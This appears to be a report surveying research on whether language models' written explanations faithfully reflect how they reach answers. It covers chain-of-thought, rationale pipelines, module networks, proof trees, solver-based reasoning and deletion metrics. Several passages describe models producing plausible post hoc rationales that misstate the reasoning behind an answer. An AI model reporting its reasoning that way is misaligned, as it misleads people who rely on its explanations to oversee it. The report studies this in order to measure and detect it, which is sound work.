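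In 2020, Sharan Narang and colleagues introduced WT5, a version of T5 that writes an answer, then the word "explanation", then a rationale. They warned that the model could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation" instead of describing how it reached its answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting, which Jason Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, puts a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model writes out its steps before answering. It follows the rationale-first order, but uses a single model for both steps and requires no training on rationales. It was meant to improve accuracy, and it helped considerably with arithmetic and symbolic problems but very little with CommonsenseQA. Chen and colleagues scored chains of thought for CommonsenseQA from two large models of the time, GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and its chains had an average score of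 0.92, while LaMDA answered 59% correctly and its chains averaged 0.99. Chains that led to wrong answers scored about as well as those that led to right ones, so a reader could not have spotted the errors by looking at how strongly the text supported the answer.

Developers now train reasoning models, typically by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers have differed in how much of it they show users. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the original chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary. DeepSeek-R1, released with open weights in January 2025, shows its reasoning in full. Anthropic made the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet visible in February 2025 but introduced summaries with its Claude 4 models that May.

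A model's answer may depend on its full reasoning but cannot depend on a summary of that reasoning, because the summary is generated in a further step. The summary is therefore post hoc even when the reasoning is not, and it may leave out the step that decided the answer. The reply often contains another explanation, which the model writes after its reasoning has ended. Anyone judging such a system needs to know which of these texts they are reading and whether they can obtain the full reasoning for the tests that edit it.

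### Why pipelines do worse on commonsense questions

A pipeline uses one model to extract or write an explanation and another to answer the question using only that explanation. Pipelines suit questions whose answers are in a passage, because a highlighted sentence can contain everything the answering model needs. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith, 2020) tested whether they also suit written rationales.

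They trained versions of T5-Base, a model with 220 million parameters, on both versions of CoS-E and on E-SNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. In their pipeline, one of these models wrote a rationale from the question, without seeing correct answers in training, and another used the rationale and the list of options to choose an answer. The joint model wrote an answer followed by a rationale. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, and its last two columns are for models that received human rationales.

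| Dataset | Answer only | Joint model | Pipeline | Human rationale | Human rationale and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-SNLI | 91.0 | 90.8 | 89.1 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| CoS-E, first version | 69.2 | 64.8 | 53.5 | 84.8 | 90.4 |
| CoS-E, second version | 61.8 | 55.6 | 45.5 | 68.6 | 80.8 |

The pipeline scored more than 10 points lower than the joint model on both versions of CoS-E, although it had twice as many parameters. Wiegreffe and colleagues found two causes. One is that a useful rationale has to argue for a particular answer, so the model writing it must first choose one, and the pipeline's rationale model was not trained to do that. When the researchers gave the pipeline's answering model the joint model's rationales instead, its accuracy on the first version of CoS-E rose from 53.5% to 62.0%.

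The other cause is that a rationale usually complements the question instead of replacing it. Someone who reads only the rationale that a hamburger with friends indicates a good time has to guess the question. Even with human rationales, the answering model gained 5.6 points on the first version of CoS-E and 12.2 on the second when it was also given the question. It gained only about one point on E-SNLI, whose annotators were told to write self-contained rationales. Such instructions can improve a pipeline, but answering an unseen question remains just as unnatural a task.

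The human rationales also reveal a good deal about the answer. A model given the rationale but not the question picked the right option out of three 84.8% of the time. A pipeline that reached this accuracy would be faithful by construction, but many of its rationales might do little more than name the answer.

Other designs try to fix the problems with writing the rationale before the answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe a system by Sawan Kumar and Partha Talukdar that writes a separate rationale for every possible label before choosing among them. The system doesn't have to guess which answer to defend, but this is practical only when all the questions share the same few labels. Veronica Latcinnik and Jonathan Berant let the answering model see the question but limited the model's complexity, which makes it more likely to rely on the rationale.

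### Testing whether the answer and the rationale are connected

Since the joint model answered better, Wiegreffe and colleagues asked whether its rationales could be faithful. They proposed two tests of whether the answer and the rationale are associated inside the model.

Both tests need a measure of rationale quality. The researchers trained one model to answer from the question alone and another to answer from the question and a rationale, then subtracted the first model's accuracy from the second's. Human rationales scored +21.3 points on the first version of CoS-E, while the joint model's rationales scored −6.2. A good argument for a wrong answer also lowers accuracy, so a negative score does not necessarily mean that a rationale is badly written.

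The robustness equivalence test adds random noise to the numerical representation of every input token. If the noise degrades the rationale but not the answer, or the reverse, the two cannot be closely connected. On the first version of CoS-E, both were fairly stable up to a noise variance of 15. Answer accuracy dropped most steeply between 15 and 20, and rationale quality was lowest at 20. In the hamburger example, the model still answered "have fun" and gave a valid rationale at 15, but it did neither at 20. Results on the other datasets were similar, so the model passed the test.

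This is weak evidence, because the same network produces the answer and the rationale, and heavy noise damages everything it writes. At a noise level of 20, the explanation for the hamburger question had become "a hamburger is a hamburger". Even two unrelated skills would probably have failed together. Chen and colleagues repeated the test on ECQA with a larger T5. At moderate noise, the answer-first model sometimes switched to a wrong answer and wrote a reasonable-sounding rationale for it. The rationale changed with the answer, as the test requires, but a rationale invented to justify whatever answer the model had just written would also have changed.

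The feature importance agreement test checks whether the same input words matter for both outputs. The importance of input token i for a set T of output tokens is

a(i) = Σₖ ‖∂ℓₖ/∂xᵢ‖₁, summed over every token k in T,

where xᵢ is the vector that represents the input token and ℓₖ is the model's score for output token k. The sum is large if small changes to the input token would strongly affect those scores. The researchers calculated it once with the answer as T and once with the rationale.

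They then removed the 10%, 20% or 30% of tokens that mattered most for either the answer or the rationale, retrained the model on the shortened inputs and measured the other output. Removing the tokens important for the rationale reduced answer accuracy more than removing random tokens did, though less than removing the tokens important for the answer. Removing the tokens important for the answer also damaged the rationales more than removing random tokens did. Both results held on all three datasets, so the model passed this test as well.

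The agreement is more specific than a shared sharp drop in performance under noise, but CoS-E questions average fewer than 14 tokens, and in a text that short, a few content words probably matter for almost any task. The test also involves retraining, so it measures how much information a new model loses, which may differ from what the original model used.

Wiegreffe and colleagues present association as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. The first-name model could pass both tests even though its rationale about the film and the novel is unfaithful. Noise could destroy its answer and its rationale at the same noise level, and deleting "Miyazaki" from the passage would damage both. Failing either test would be more informative, because a rationale unconnected to the answer cannot explain it.

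### Guiding the rationale with highlights

Some researchers try to tie a written rationale to the model's computation by giving the model a highlight of the words that mattered and training it to write the rationale around them. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) compared the simplest way to get a highlight, asking the model for one, with choosing words by attention or gradients on two classification tasks. The words that models listed tended to match human highlights better but were generally less faithful. A highlight used to tie a rationale to the computation should therefore come from the model's internals.

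Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, built such a system, called G-TEx, in four steps:

1. They trained a model to predict only the answer.
2. For each example, they chose the attention head that contributed most to the prediction in the last decoder layer, and used its weights to score single tokens, pairs of tokens from the two parts of the input, or pairs of longer spans.
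3. They turned the result into a graph with a node for each token. Links joined the top 30% of single tokens to one another, or joined the tokens within each important pair.
4. They inserted a graph layer three-quarters of the way up the encoder of a joint model and trained it to write an answer and a rationale. The layer updates each token's representation using the average of its neighbours in the graph, so information flows between the highlighted words.

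They tested the system by inserting adjectives into the input. If an insertion changed the answer but the new rationale didn't mention the inserted word, the rationale counted as unfaithful. The table compares ordinary joint models with G-TEx for the highlight type that gave the lowest overall rate. The models are T5-large and BART-large, another text-to-text transformer. ComVE asks which of two statements is against common sense.

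| Model, dataset and highlight | Unfaithful, all examples | Unfaithful, where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI, span pairs | 17.7% → 10.1% | 47.7% → 33.3% |
| BART, e-SNLI, span pairs | 22.5% → 14.6% | 57.7% → 45.2% |
| T5, ComVE, single tokens | 69.0% → 57.5% | 92.4% → 90.5% |
| BART, ComVE, single tokens | 70.5% → 58.3% | 91.1% → 87.9% |

The largest improvement, 12.18 percentage points, was for BART on ComVE, but little of it came from better rationales. G-TEx mostly made the answers harder to change, so there were fewer cases in which a rationale could fail. Dividing the first column by the second shows that insertions changed the answer in about 77% of examples without the graph layer and 66% with it. If that share had stayed at 77%, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 68%. When an answer on ComVE did change, the rationale still omitted the inserted word in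 nearly nine in ten examples. The gains on e-SNLI are more convincing because the rationales there included the inserted word noticeably more often.

The type of highlight also matters. On ComVE, T5 did worse with highlighted pairs of tokens or spans than with no highlights, with overall rates of about 77% and 76% compared with 69%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that pairs help when a task depends on comparing two parts of the input. In ComVE the first part is always the same question, so links to it add little.

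Results on ECQA, the multiple-choice dataset, were mixed. Almost all the T5 versions of G-TEx had lower unfaithfulness than the baselines, but every method based on BART, including the baselines, was unfaithful 100% of the time. BART's accuracy also fell, from 56.9% without the graph layer to 52.7% with single-token highlights and 44.4% with span pairs. Sun, who co-wrote the study, later concluded that the benefits of this approach can depend on the model and the task.

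The highlights come from the model trained only to answer, while the answer that users see comes from the joint model with the graph layer. The rationale may therefore refer to words that influenced the first model but not the second. Even when both models rely on the same words, a rationale can mention a word and misdescribe its role, for instance by treating "novel" as evidence for Jones when the model used it to rule her out.

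CLUE, a later method that Sun developed for fact-checking, needs neither the separate model nor any retraining. It finds pairs of spans that agree or conflict between a claim and its evidence, and uses them to guide the model in explaining its uncertainty. One version lists the pairs in the prompt, while another steers the model's attention towards them. Steering gave the more faithful explanations, but people found the prompted ones more helpful, possibly because short fragments leave out context that readers need.

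## Answering through a structured representation of meaning

The span pairs that CLUE finds have some structure, but the explanation is still prose, and nothing forces the answer to agree with it. A structured representation has parts that another program can read, so designers can decide how much the answer depends on it. A system may predict the structure alongside the answer, add it to the prompt as extra text, or compute the answer from it. Only the third design can be faithful by construction, and the guarantee covers only some of the system's steps.

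### A structure predicted beside the answer

QED, the framework behind the three-step analysis of the Miyazaki question, has a precise definition. Lamm and colleagues define an explanation as a triple ⟨s, e, a⟩:

- s is one sentence of the passage, given by the positions of its first and last words.
- e is a list of referential equalities, which may be empty. Each is a pair (φ, π), where φ is a phrase in the question and π is a phrase in s that refers to the same thing.
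- a is a list of one or more answers. Each is a pair (π, ξ), where π is the phrase in s that gives the answer and ξ is the full phrase in the passage that π stands for.

In the running example, s covers words 1 to 16 of the passage. The only equality is between words 3 to 7 of the question, "the film howl's moving castle", and words 1 to 3 of the sentence. The answer is words 15 and 16, "Hayao Miyazaki", which is both π and ξ. If the sentence instead said "She won Wimbledon in 2019" and an earlier sentence named Simona Halep, π would be "She" and ξ would be "Simona Halep".

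A program derives the entailment pattern from the triple by replacing each pair of matched phrases with a variable and the answer with a placeholder. This gives the entailment step shown earlier. The explanation is correct if the resulting sentence entails an answer to the question.

QED also allows for phrases that a sentence leaves out. For example, a passage about the eleventh season of America's Got Talent says that Grace VanderWaal "was announced as the winner", and QED adds an implicit "of" phrase to match the season in the question. But QED assumes that one sentence justifies the answer once a reader has resolved such references, so it cannot explain an answer that combines several sentences.

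Lamm and colleagues trained a baseline model to produce both the answer and the explanation. With q for the question, d for the Wikipedia page and c for the passage, it computes

p(a, e | q, d, c) = p₁(a | q, d, c) · p₂(e | a, q, d, c).

The model answers first, so its explanation is post hoc. The two components share their numerical representations of phrases, and training them together raised answer accuracy from 73.4% to 74.5%. Learning to match phrases apparently helps the model answer, but the answer still doesn't depend on the specific matches it displays. Lamm and colleagues say their baselines offer no causal guarantee, and they leave faithful QED explanations to future work.

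They consider QED promising for that work because a sentence cannot answer a question about something unless it refers to that thing. If the equality fails, the sentence no longer answers the question. This holds for the sentence, but a model that returns the first personal name does not need the equality. The argument suggests testing a model by replacing "Howl's Moving Castle" in the opening sentence with the title of another film. A model that relied on the equality should then stop answering "Miyazaki", while one that returns the first personal name would still give that answer.

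### A structure added to the prompt

A graph in the prompt comes before the answer, so it can at least influence what the model answers. In *Leveraging Structured Information for Explainable Multi-hop Question Answering and Reasoning*, Li and Du (2023) had GPT-3.5 list the entities in each passage and then write triples that relate them, such as (Heidi Rosemarie Brühl, was born in, Gräfelfing). They placed each passage's triples after its text and asked the model to answer step by step. For comparison, they replaced the triples with a list of every possible pair of entities, without relations.

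They used 500 questions each from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another multi-hop dataset, and supplied only the paragraphs needed to answer them. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer. The last column gives the share of reasoning chains that two annotators judged correct, for 100 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA.

| Prompt | HotpotQA, exact match | 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match | Reasoning judged correct |
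|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| Passages and entity pairs | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Passages and semantic graph | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.88 |

Entity pairs alone, without relations, account for three of the five points gained on HotpotQA, three of the six on 2WikiMultiHopQA, and six of the seven in judged reasoning. Adding the relations improved the results by only 10 questions on HotpotQA, 15 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and one reasoning chain. When the model wrote the graph in one step, without listing the entities first, exact match was 0.61 on HotpotQA and 0.47 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, about the same as with the pairs. Perhaps the prompt helps mostly by repeating the names that could be answers or links between facts.

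The gain also depends on the chain of thought. When the model answered HotpotQA questions directly, adding the semantic graph lowered F1 from 0.63 to 0.59, though recall rose from 0.78 to 0.82. Li and Du prefer recall because a generated answer such as "Stange, Norway" is right even when the reference answer is only "Stange".

They describe the reasoning as more faithful, but their annotators judged whether it was factual and free of invented content, which this report calls grounded. In one example, the question was where the performer of the song "Marcel" was born. Given only the passages, the model wrote that she was born in "Gräfelfing, Upper Sing" and answered "Germany Sing", which appears nowhere in the text. Given a graph as well, it wrote "Gräfelfing, Upper Bavaria". The passage better supports the second chain of reasoning, but the model may have reached it by reading the passage,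 the graph or both.

None of Li and Du's experiments altered the graph to see whether the answer would change. A simple test would change "Gräfelfing" to "Hamburg" in the triples and leave the passage as it is. In one of their examples, the model correctly names Prince Robert as the paternal grandfather of Princess Anne of Orléans, but the three triples printed for the example don't mention him. Unless the printed graph is abridged, the model must have found him in the passage. Other cases suggest that the graph does influence the output. In about three of 100 cases, the graph was incomplete and the model wrote that it gave no information about the question, although the passage was still available. The graph therefore affects some outputs, but a reader cannot tell which ones.

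### A question split into steps

Another way to bind the structure to the answer is to break the question into simpler ones and answer those. Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *BREAK It Down*, defined a format for this and had crowd workers apply it to 83,978 questions from ten datasets. A decomposition is a sequence of steps ⟨s¹, …, sⁿ⟩. Each step applies one of 13 operators, such as selecting entities, filtering them, counting them or comparing two results, and may refer to the results of earlier steps. The last step returns the answer. "Were Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood of the same nationality?" becomes:

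1. Return Scott Derrickson.
2. Return Ed Wood.
3. Return the nationality of #1.
4. Return the nationality of #2.
5. Return if #3 is the same as #4.

The references turn the list into a graph, in which step 5 depends on steps 3 and 4. The steps are in ordinary English, so people without training in logic can read and write them. The steps describe only the question, so the same five would apply to a database, a set of images or a text.

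A system that answers from text needs a reading model for each step, and each step can introduce a mistake. Wolfson and colleagues therefore also provide coarser decompositions that merge steps. In one, the first step is "Return the actress that played Pearl Gallagher on the TV sitcom Different Strokes". A reading model may handle this phrase better as a whole, but the explanation no longer shows how the model found the actress.

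Combining human-written decompositions from the dataset with a reading model raised F1 on HotpotQA from 43.3 to 52.4 in a setting where the system had to find the relevant documents itself. New questions do not come with human decompositions, so a parser has to write them. In a manual analysis, the parser that Wolfson and colleagues trained for this was correct only 54% of the time.

Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable AMR-Based Question Decomposition for Multi-hop Question Answering*, avoided the need for annotated decompositions. Their system, QDAMR, starts from an abstract meaning representation (AMR), a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose edges are the relations between them. One of their questions asks which government position a woman held, and identifies her only as the actress who played Corliss Archer in *Kiss and Tell*. The system handles it as follows:

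1. A parser turns the question into an AMR graph. The position is the main unknown.
2. An algorithm finds a second unknown, the woman, and cuts the graph there.
3. A text generator turns the cut-off part into a question about who portrayed Corliss Archer, and a reading model answers "Shirley Temple".
4. The system puts "Shirley Temple" in place of the woman, generates the remaining question and has the reading model answer it.

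QDAMR reached an F1 of 78.4 on HotpotQA, compared with 68.2 and 73.4 for two earlier decomposition systems that used the same type of reading model. The result depends on the AMR parser, as exact match ranged from 58.9% to 63.4% across three parsers with the same text generator.

Here the system uses the structure to produce its answer, because the answer to one question becomes part of the next. But the reading model also receives the passages. If they mention only one government position, the model may return that position whatever name the question contains, in which case "Shirley Temple" would have no effect on the answer. The decomposition also doesn't explain how the reading model answered either question. Deng and colleagues call the system intrinsically interpretable, which is fair for the order of the steps, but the way the model carries out each step remains unexplained.

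### Modules that may not do what their names say

A neural module network uses a separate trained component for each kind of step. A parser maps the question to a program, and an executor runs the program by passing the output of one module to the next. The program for "Are all dogs black?", described earlier, came from such a network. In full, it is

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs]))).

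The program determines which modules run and in what order, but each module is a neural network, usually trained only to help produce the right final answer. One module can therefore end up performing another's function, as the counting module may do here. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to measure systematically how often modules do what their names suggest, a property it calls module-wise faithfulness.

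They gave each network the correct program, so that parsing errors would not lower the modules' scores, and compared the modules' outputs with human annotations. For 536 examples from NLVR2, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is true of two images, annotators drew boxes around the objects that each module should return. The score is the F1 between those boxes and the boxes that the module gave a probability above 0.5.

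For 215 questions from DROP, which require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a passage, annotators marked the spans that each module should select. A module spreads a total probability of 1 over the words of the passage, and its score is

I = −Σᵢ log(probability on span i).

Lower scores are better. Suppose a passage mentions two touchdowns and *find* should select both. With natural logarithms, a module that puts 0.5 on each scores 1.39, the best possible score for two spans. A module that puts 0.99 on the first and 0.001 on the second scores 6.92.

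The table gives the results on images. An ordinary model without modules was 71.7% accurate. The highest F1 any network could reach was 0.89, because the object detector did not always propose a suitable box.

| Network | Accuracy | Module F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible counting module | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Counting with a small graph network | 69.6% | 0.28 |
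| Small graph network, words without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small graph network, pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small graph network, both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The flexible counting module has access to the objects' visual features, so it can find and filter the objects itself, and the modules that should do this never learn to. If the counting module only adds up the probabilities it receives, the other modules have to find and filter the objects, but the counts are poor because 20 boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one object. The small graph network is a compromise, with fewer than 300 parameters and no access to the visual features, but it learns to ignore overlapping and improbable boxes.

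The other two remedies change the modules' input and training. In a transformer, the vector for "car" in "red car" may already carry the information that the car is red, so *find[car]* can return only red cars and leave *filter[red]* with nothing to remove. The same mixing makes attention maps hard to read. To prevent it, Subramanian and colleagues hid the words that a module was not meant to use. In one example, *find[llamas]* had failed to select any llamas, presumably because its input carried information from the word "eating" and the llamas in the picture were not eating. It succeeded once that word was hidden. The researchers also pretrained *find* and *filter* on another dataset that gives the correct boxes.

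Together the remedies raised the module score from 0.11 to 0.47 and lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. The improvement is large, but the score is still about half the possible maximum.

The results on text were similar. Some of the networks trained on correct programs for 4,000 questions, while the others had to learn from the answers alone which programs to write.

| Network for DROP | Answer F1 | Module score (lower is better) |
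|---|---|---|
| No correct programs, with a module that answers directly | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No correct programs, without that module | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Correct programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Correct programs and supervised modules | 65.7 | 6.5 |

The network trained on correct programs alone had the worst module score in the table, so a network can evidently learn to write the right program without its modules learning to carry it out. Some modules became much more faithful, with no loss of accuracy, when they were supervised with numbers and dates extracted from the passage by simple rules. Removing the module that answers directly also improved faithfulness, but it lowered F1 by 2.7 points.

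A missing operation can be as harmful as an overly flexible one. To answer which touchdown was longest, the network should call *find* and then a module that selects the largest number. Without the second module, *find* has to pick the longest touchdown itself. When Subramanian and colleagues left out the sorting and comparison modules, the score worsened to 8.4, apparently from the supervised network's 6.5.

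The measure cannot distinguish incompetence from unfaithfulness, because it compares a module's output with what a person would expect. *Find* scored 0.71 for dogs but only 0.05 for safety pins, which are small and rare in the training data. A low score can mean either that a module does its own task badly or that it has taken over another module's task, and someone debugging the system would want to know which.

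More faithful modules did not always make a better model. On images, the least faithful network tended to generalise best to new kinds of programs. In the only such experiment on text, the more faithful networks generalised better. Networks that had learned to find maximums answered questions about minimums with an F1 of 78.3 if their modules had been supervised and 32.3 if not.

### Proof trees that decide the answer

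Science questions often depend on facts that the question doesn't state, and a proof can supply them. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) answers questions with an entailment tree, in which each statement follows from the statements beneath it. It turns every answer option into a hypothesis, tries to prove each one, and picks the option with the highest-scoring proof.

A single T5 model with 11 billion parameters does three jobs. It generates premises that might entail a hypothesis, gives each statement a direct score between 0 and 1 for whether it is true, and gives each inference a score for whether it is valid. The proof score of a hypothesis H with premises p₁ to pₖ is

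proof(H) = s(p₁) × … × s(pₖ) × entailment(p₁, …, pₖ ⊢ H),

where s(p) is the higher of a premise's direct score and its own proof score. The system keeps expanding the tree as long as this raises the score of the statement it is trying to prove.

For example, Entailer gives an uncertain score to the hypothesis that a suit of armour conducts electricity, but high scores to the premises that a suit of armour is made of metal and that metals conduct electricity. With invented numbers, the hypothesis might have a direct score of 0.60, the premises scores of 0.98 and 0.97, and the inference a score of 0.95. The proof score is then 0.90, so the system keeps the proof.

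Answers chosen by proof were 75.2% accurate on OBQA and 75.4% on QuaRTz, two sets of multiple-choice science questions. The same model's direct answers were 75.2% and 74.1% accurate, so choosing by proof did not reduce accuracy. Tafjord and colleagues also tried using the direct answer whenever its confidence score was higher than the proof's. Accuracy barely changed, but the chosen answer was not the one with the best proof for 16.8% of OBQA questions and 14.2% of QuaRTz questions. The proofs look the same in either case, so a reader of this combined system cannot tell which proofs determined the answer.

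Without the shortcut, the proof score always determines the answer. But the proof does not explain where the individual scores come from, and the neural network might score an inference highly only because the conclusion sounds true. Tafjord and colleagues examined 51 OBQA questions that the proofs got wrong and the direct answers got right. False premises caused 33% of the errors and faulty reasoning caused 47%, including near-tautologies (20% of all the errors), in which a premise almost repeats the hypothesis. In those cases the proof score is little more than the direct score.

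The winning proof tree is also only part of the reason for the answer. Entailer generates proofs even for false hypotheses. For example, an early version generated one for the claim that a rabbit has six legs, using the premises that a rabbit is an animal and that animals have six legs. The system chooses the option whose proof scores highest, so a complete explanation would also show the other proofs and their scores.

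### Programs that a solver runs

In the designs that tie the answer most closely to the representation, the reasoning is done by a solver, a conventional program that applies fixed rules and always gives the same result for the same input. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divide the work into two stages. In the translation stage, a language model turns the question into a chain of sub-questions in English, interleaved with code. In the problem-solving stage, a solver runs the code and returns the answer.

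The code depends on the task. For arithmetic, it is Python. For a story about a family, it is a list of relations such as "Vincent is Dorothy's son" and "Dorothy is Gabrielle's daughter", and the solver applies the rule that a daughter's son is a grandson. For "Would a pear sink in water?", the model writes the densities of a pear and of water, converts them into statements in Datalog, a logic language, and adds a rule for when something sinks.

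The table gives the percentage of correct answers with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, when the model generated one chain per question.

| Dataset | Answer only | Ordinary chain of thought | Program and solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 72.3 |
| CLUTRR (family relations) | 42.0 | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Date Understanding | 51.3 | 59.9 | 81.6 |
| Sports Understanding | 71.9 | 98.6 | 99.1 |
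| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 63.9 | 72.5 | 63.0 |

The solver helped most with calculation. On StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", the method did slightly worse than answering without any reasoning. Lyu and colleagues examined the questions that only the ordinary chain of thought got right and attributed 29% of the failures to syntax errors, which probably occurred because Codex had seen little Datalog in training. They also note that these questions are often hard because they require recalling facts, which a solver cannot help with.

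When Codex had to state the result of its own program instead of passing the program to a solver, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.3% to 21.5%, close to its score when it answered without reasoning. Codex usually couldn't work out the answer itself, so it is very unlikely to have chosen an answer first and written a program to match. For school mathematics, this is good evidence that the program is more than a post hoc justification. The same argument doesn't apply to StrategyQA, where Codex did as well without a program.

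### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee in such a system covers only the step from program to answer, not how the model wrote the program, and Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that this translation stage is still opaque. In the Miyazaki example, a model might translate the passage into two facts, wrote(Miyazaki, film) and wrote(Jones, novel), and the question into a query for whoever wrote the film. The solver would then return "Miyazaki", and the program would correctly explain why it returned that answer.

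Suppose the model instead links the film to whichever name comes first in the passage. It still produces the same program. If the sentence about the novel came first, the model would write wrote(Jones, film), and the solver would return "Jones". Each program fully explains the solver's answer, but a reader could not discover the first-name rule from either one. The model now applies the rule when translating the passage rather than when answering the question, and the guarantee does not cover translation.

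For general-knowledge questions, even more of the reasoning happens before the solver starts. If a question depends on comparing two densities, for example, the model supplies both values and the solver only compares them. The model could have favoured "no" from the beginning and produced densities that support it, and the program would look the same.

The guarantee does not cover the English comments either. The solver ignores them, and in their main experiments Lyu and colleagues did not require them to match the code. On the mathematics datasets, between 1.0% and 8.9% of the chains broke at least one of three consistency rules, for example because the code used a value that the comment did not mention. Someone who can't read code will probably rely on the comments, which are no more guaranteed to be faithful than any other written rationale.

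The guarantee of faithfulness also does not make the reasoning correct. Reviewers judged only 66.7% of the StrategyQA chains that led to right answers fully correct. One chain correctly concluded that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success but included the statement "Pakistan includes Pakistan, Afghanistan, and India." The explanation is faithful, and it is useful because it exposes the false premise behind the right answer.

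*Logic-LM* (2023) describes a similar system for logic problems, whose reasoning is "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". This condition is unnecessary if faithfulness means reflecting how the system reached its answer, because an incorrect program still shows how the system reached an incorrect answer. The condition is needed only if the explanation must also be true to the original problem, which is closer to groundedness.

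### Recent solvers and audits of the translation

Newer systems keep the same division of labour. *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition* (2025) has formats for four kinds of solver. In one example, it translates "Every dumpus is not red" into a rule and "Stella is a dumpus" into a fact, so a solver can conclude that Stella is not red. The invented words stop the model from relying on what it already knows, which makes such problems a favourable case for a solver. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) also has a language model write a logic program, but it relaxes the logic when the translation fails or the program doesn't give a unique answer. This should produce more answers, but those that needed the relaxation don't follow from the program by deduction alone.

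Several papers from 2026 examine the translation itself, which they call autoformalisation. Small slips can change the result. *Instruct, Not Answer* (2026) lists errors such as writing *like* in one formula and *likes* in another, which the solver treats as unrelated, dropping the "for all" from a rule, and inventing a premise. Errors that stop the program from running are easy to notice, but a program can also run and encode the wrong meaning. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) therefore follows earlier work in reporting both the share of programs that run and the accuracy of those that do.

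The solver's answer cannot reveal this second kind of error. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out that a solver certifies what follows from a program without checking that the program represents the problem, and that two different programs may give the same verdict. On the Miyazaki passage, a program that records who wrote what and one that records only the first name mentioned would both return "Miyazaki".

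*FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark for translating mathematical reasoning into formulas, distinguishes three translation failures. In error induction, a valid step is translated into a false formula. In silent correction, an invalid step is translated into a true one. In semantic drift, neither happens, but the formula means something different from the text. Silent correction is the most worrying for anyone who uses a solver to check a chain of thought, because the solver verifies a different argument from the one the model wrote.

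*LeanSide* (2026), a system that translates students' proof steps into a formal language and checks them, gives some idea of how often this happens. Experts found that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (about 19%). Most of these cases arose in the translation into the formal language. In 12 of them, the student had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the system corrected it despite being prompted to preserve the student's meaning. The rates may be different for text written by a model rather than a student. But the pattern is a serious problem for auditing, because an audit is meant to find incorrect steps, and the system misrepresented those more often.

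Two of the proposed checks compare translations with each other. *SymDiag* (2026) produces two independent encodings of each reasoning step and treats a large difference between them as a sign that the translation, rather than the reasoning, failed. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates a formula into English and back into a formula, then uses a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent. Neither check needs a correct translation for comparison, but both can miss an error that repeats. If the first formula wrongly represents Jones as the film's writer, an accurate translation into English and back will preserve the mistake.

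These papers mostly use "faithful" to mean that a formula preserves the meaning of a text. A translation that does so is grounded, and the solver's answer follows from the passage. That may be all a user needs for a single question, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote that program. The first-name translator would meet this standard on the original Miyazaki passage. To detect its error, someone would have to reorder the sentences and compare the new program with the original, since both should contain the same facts.

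## Testing highlighted text by deleting it or keeping only it

If a model relied on the highlighted words, deleting them should make its answer much less probable, and keeping only those words should leave the answer about as probable as before. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined a measure for each expectation, following earlier work by Mo Yu and colleagues. ERASER is a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the text that supports each answer.

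### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let x be the passage, h the highlight and y the answer that the model gives when it sees the whole passage. The question stays in place throughout. The measures are:

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without h)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | h alone)

A good highlight has a high comprehensiveness score and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. Either score can be negative, which means the edit made the model more confident. Because y is the model's own answer, a highlight can score well even when the answer is wrong.

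Suppose that a model answers the Miyazaki question by choosing from three names listed with it: Miyazaki, Jones and Suzuki. The highlight is "film", "written", "Hayao" and "Miyazaki", and the baseline is four other words picked at random from the passage. These probabilities for "Miyazaki" are invented:

| Text the model receives | Highlighted words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 0.90 | 0.90 |
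| Passage without the four words | 0.35 | 0.86 |
| The four words alone | 0.80 | 0.40 |

The highlight has a comprehensiveness of 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.10, while the random words score 0.04 and 0.50. Without this baseline, we couldn't tell whether 0.55 was high, because deleting any four words might have had the same effect. The baseline must also be the same size as the highlight, because larger highlights tend to score better. For example, highlighting the whole passage would give a sufficiency of 0 without explaining anything.

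### Averaging over sizes and normalising

Most methods give every word a score, so researchers have to decide how many words to highlight. DeYoung and colleagues either used the average length of the human highlights in a dataset or averaged over five sizes: the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. They call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For comprehensiveness it is

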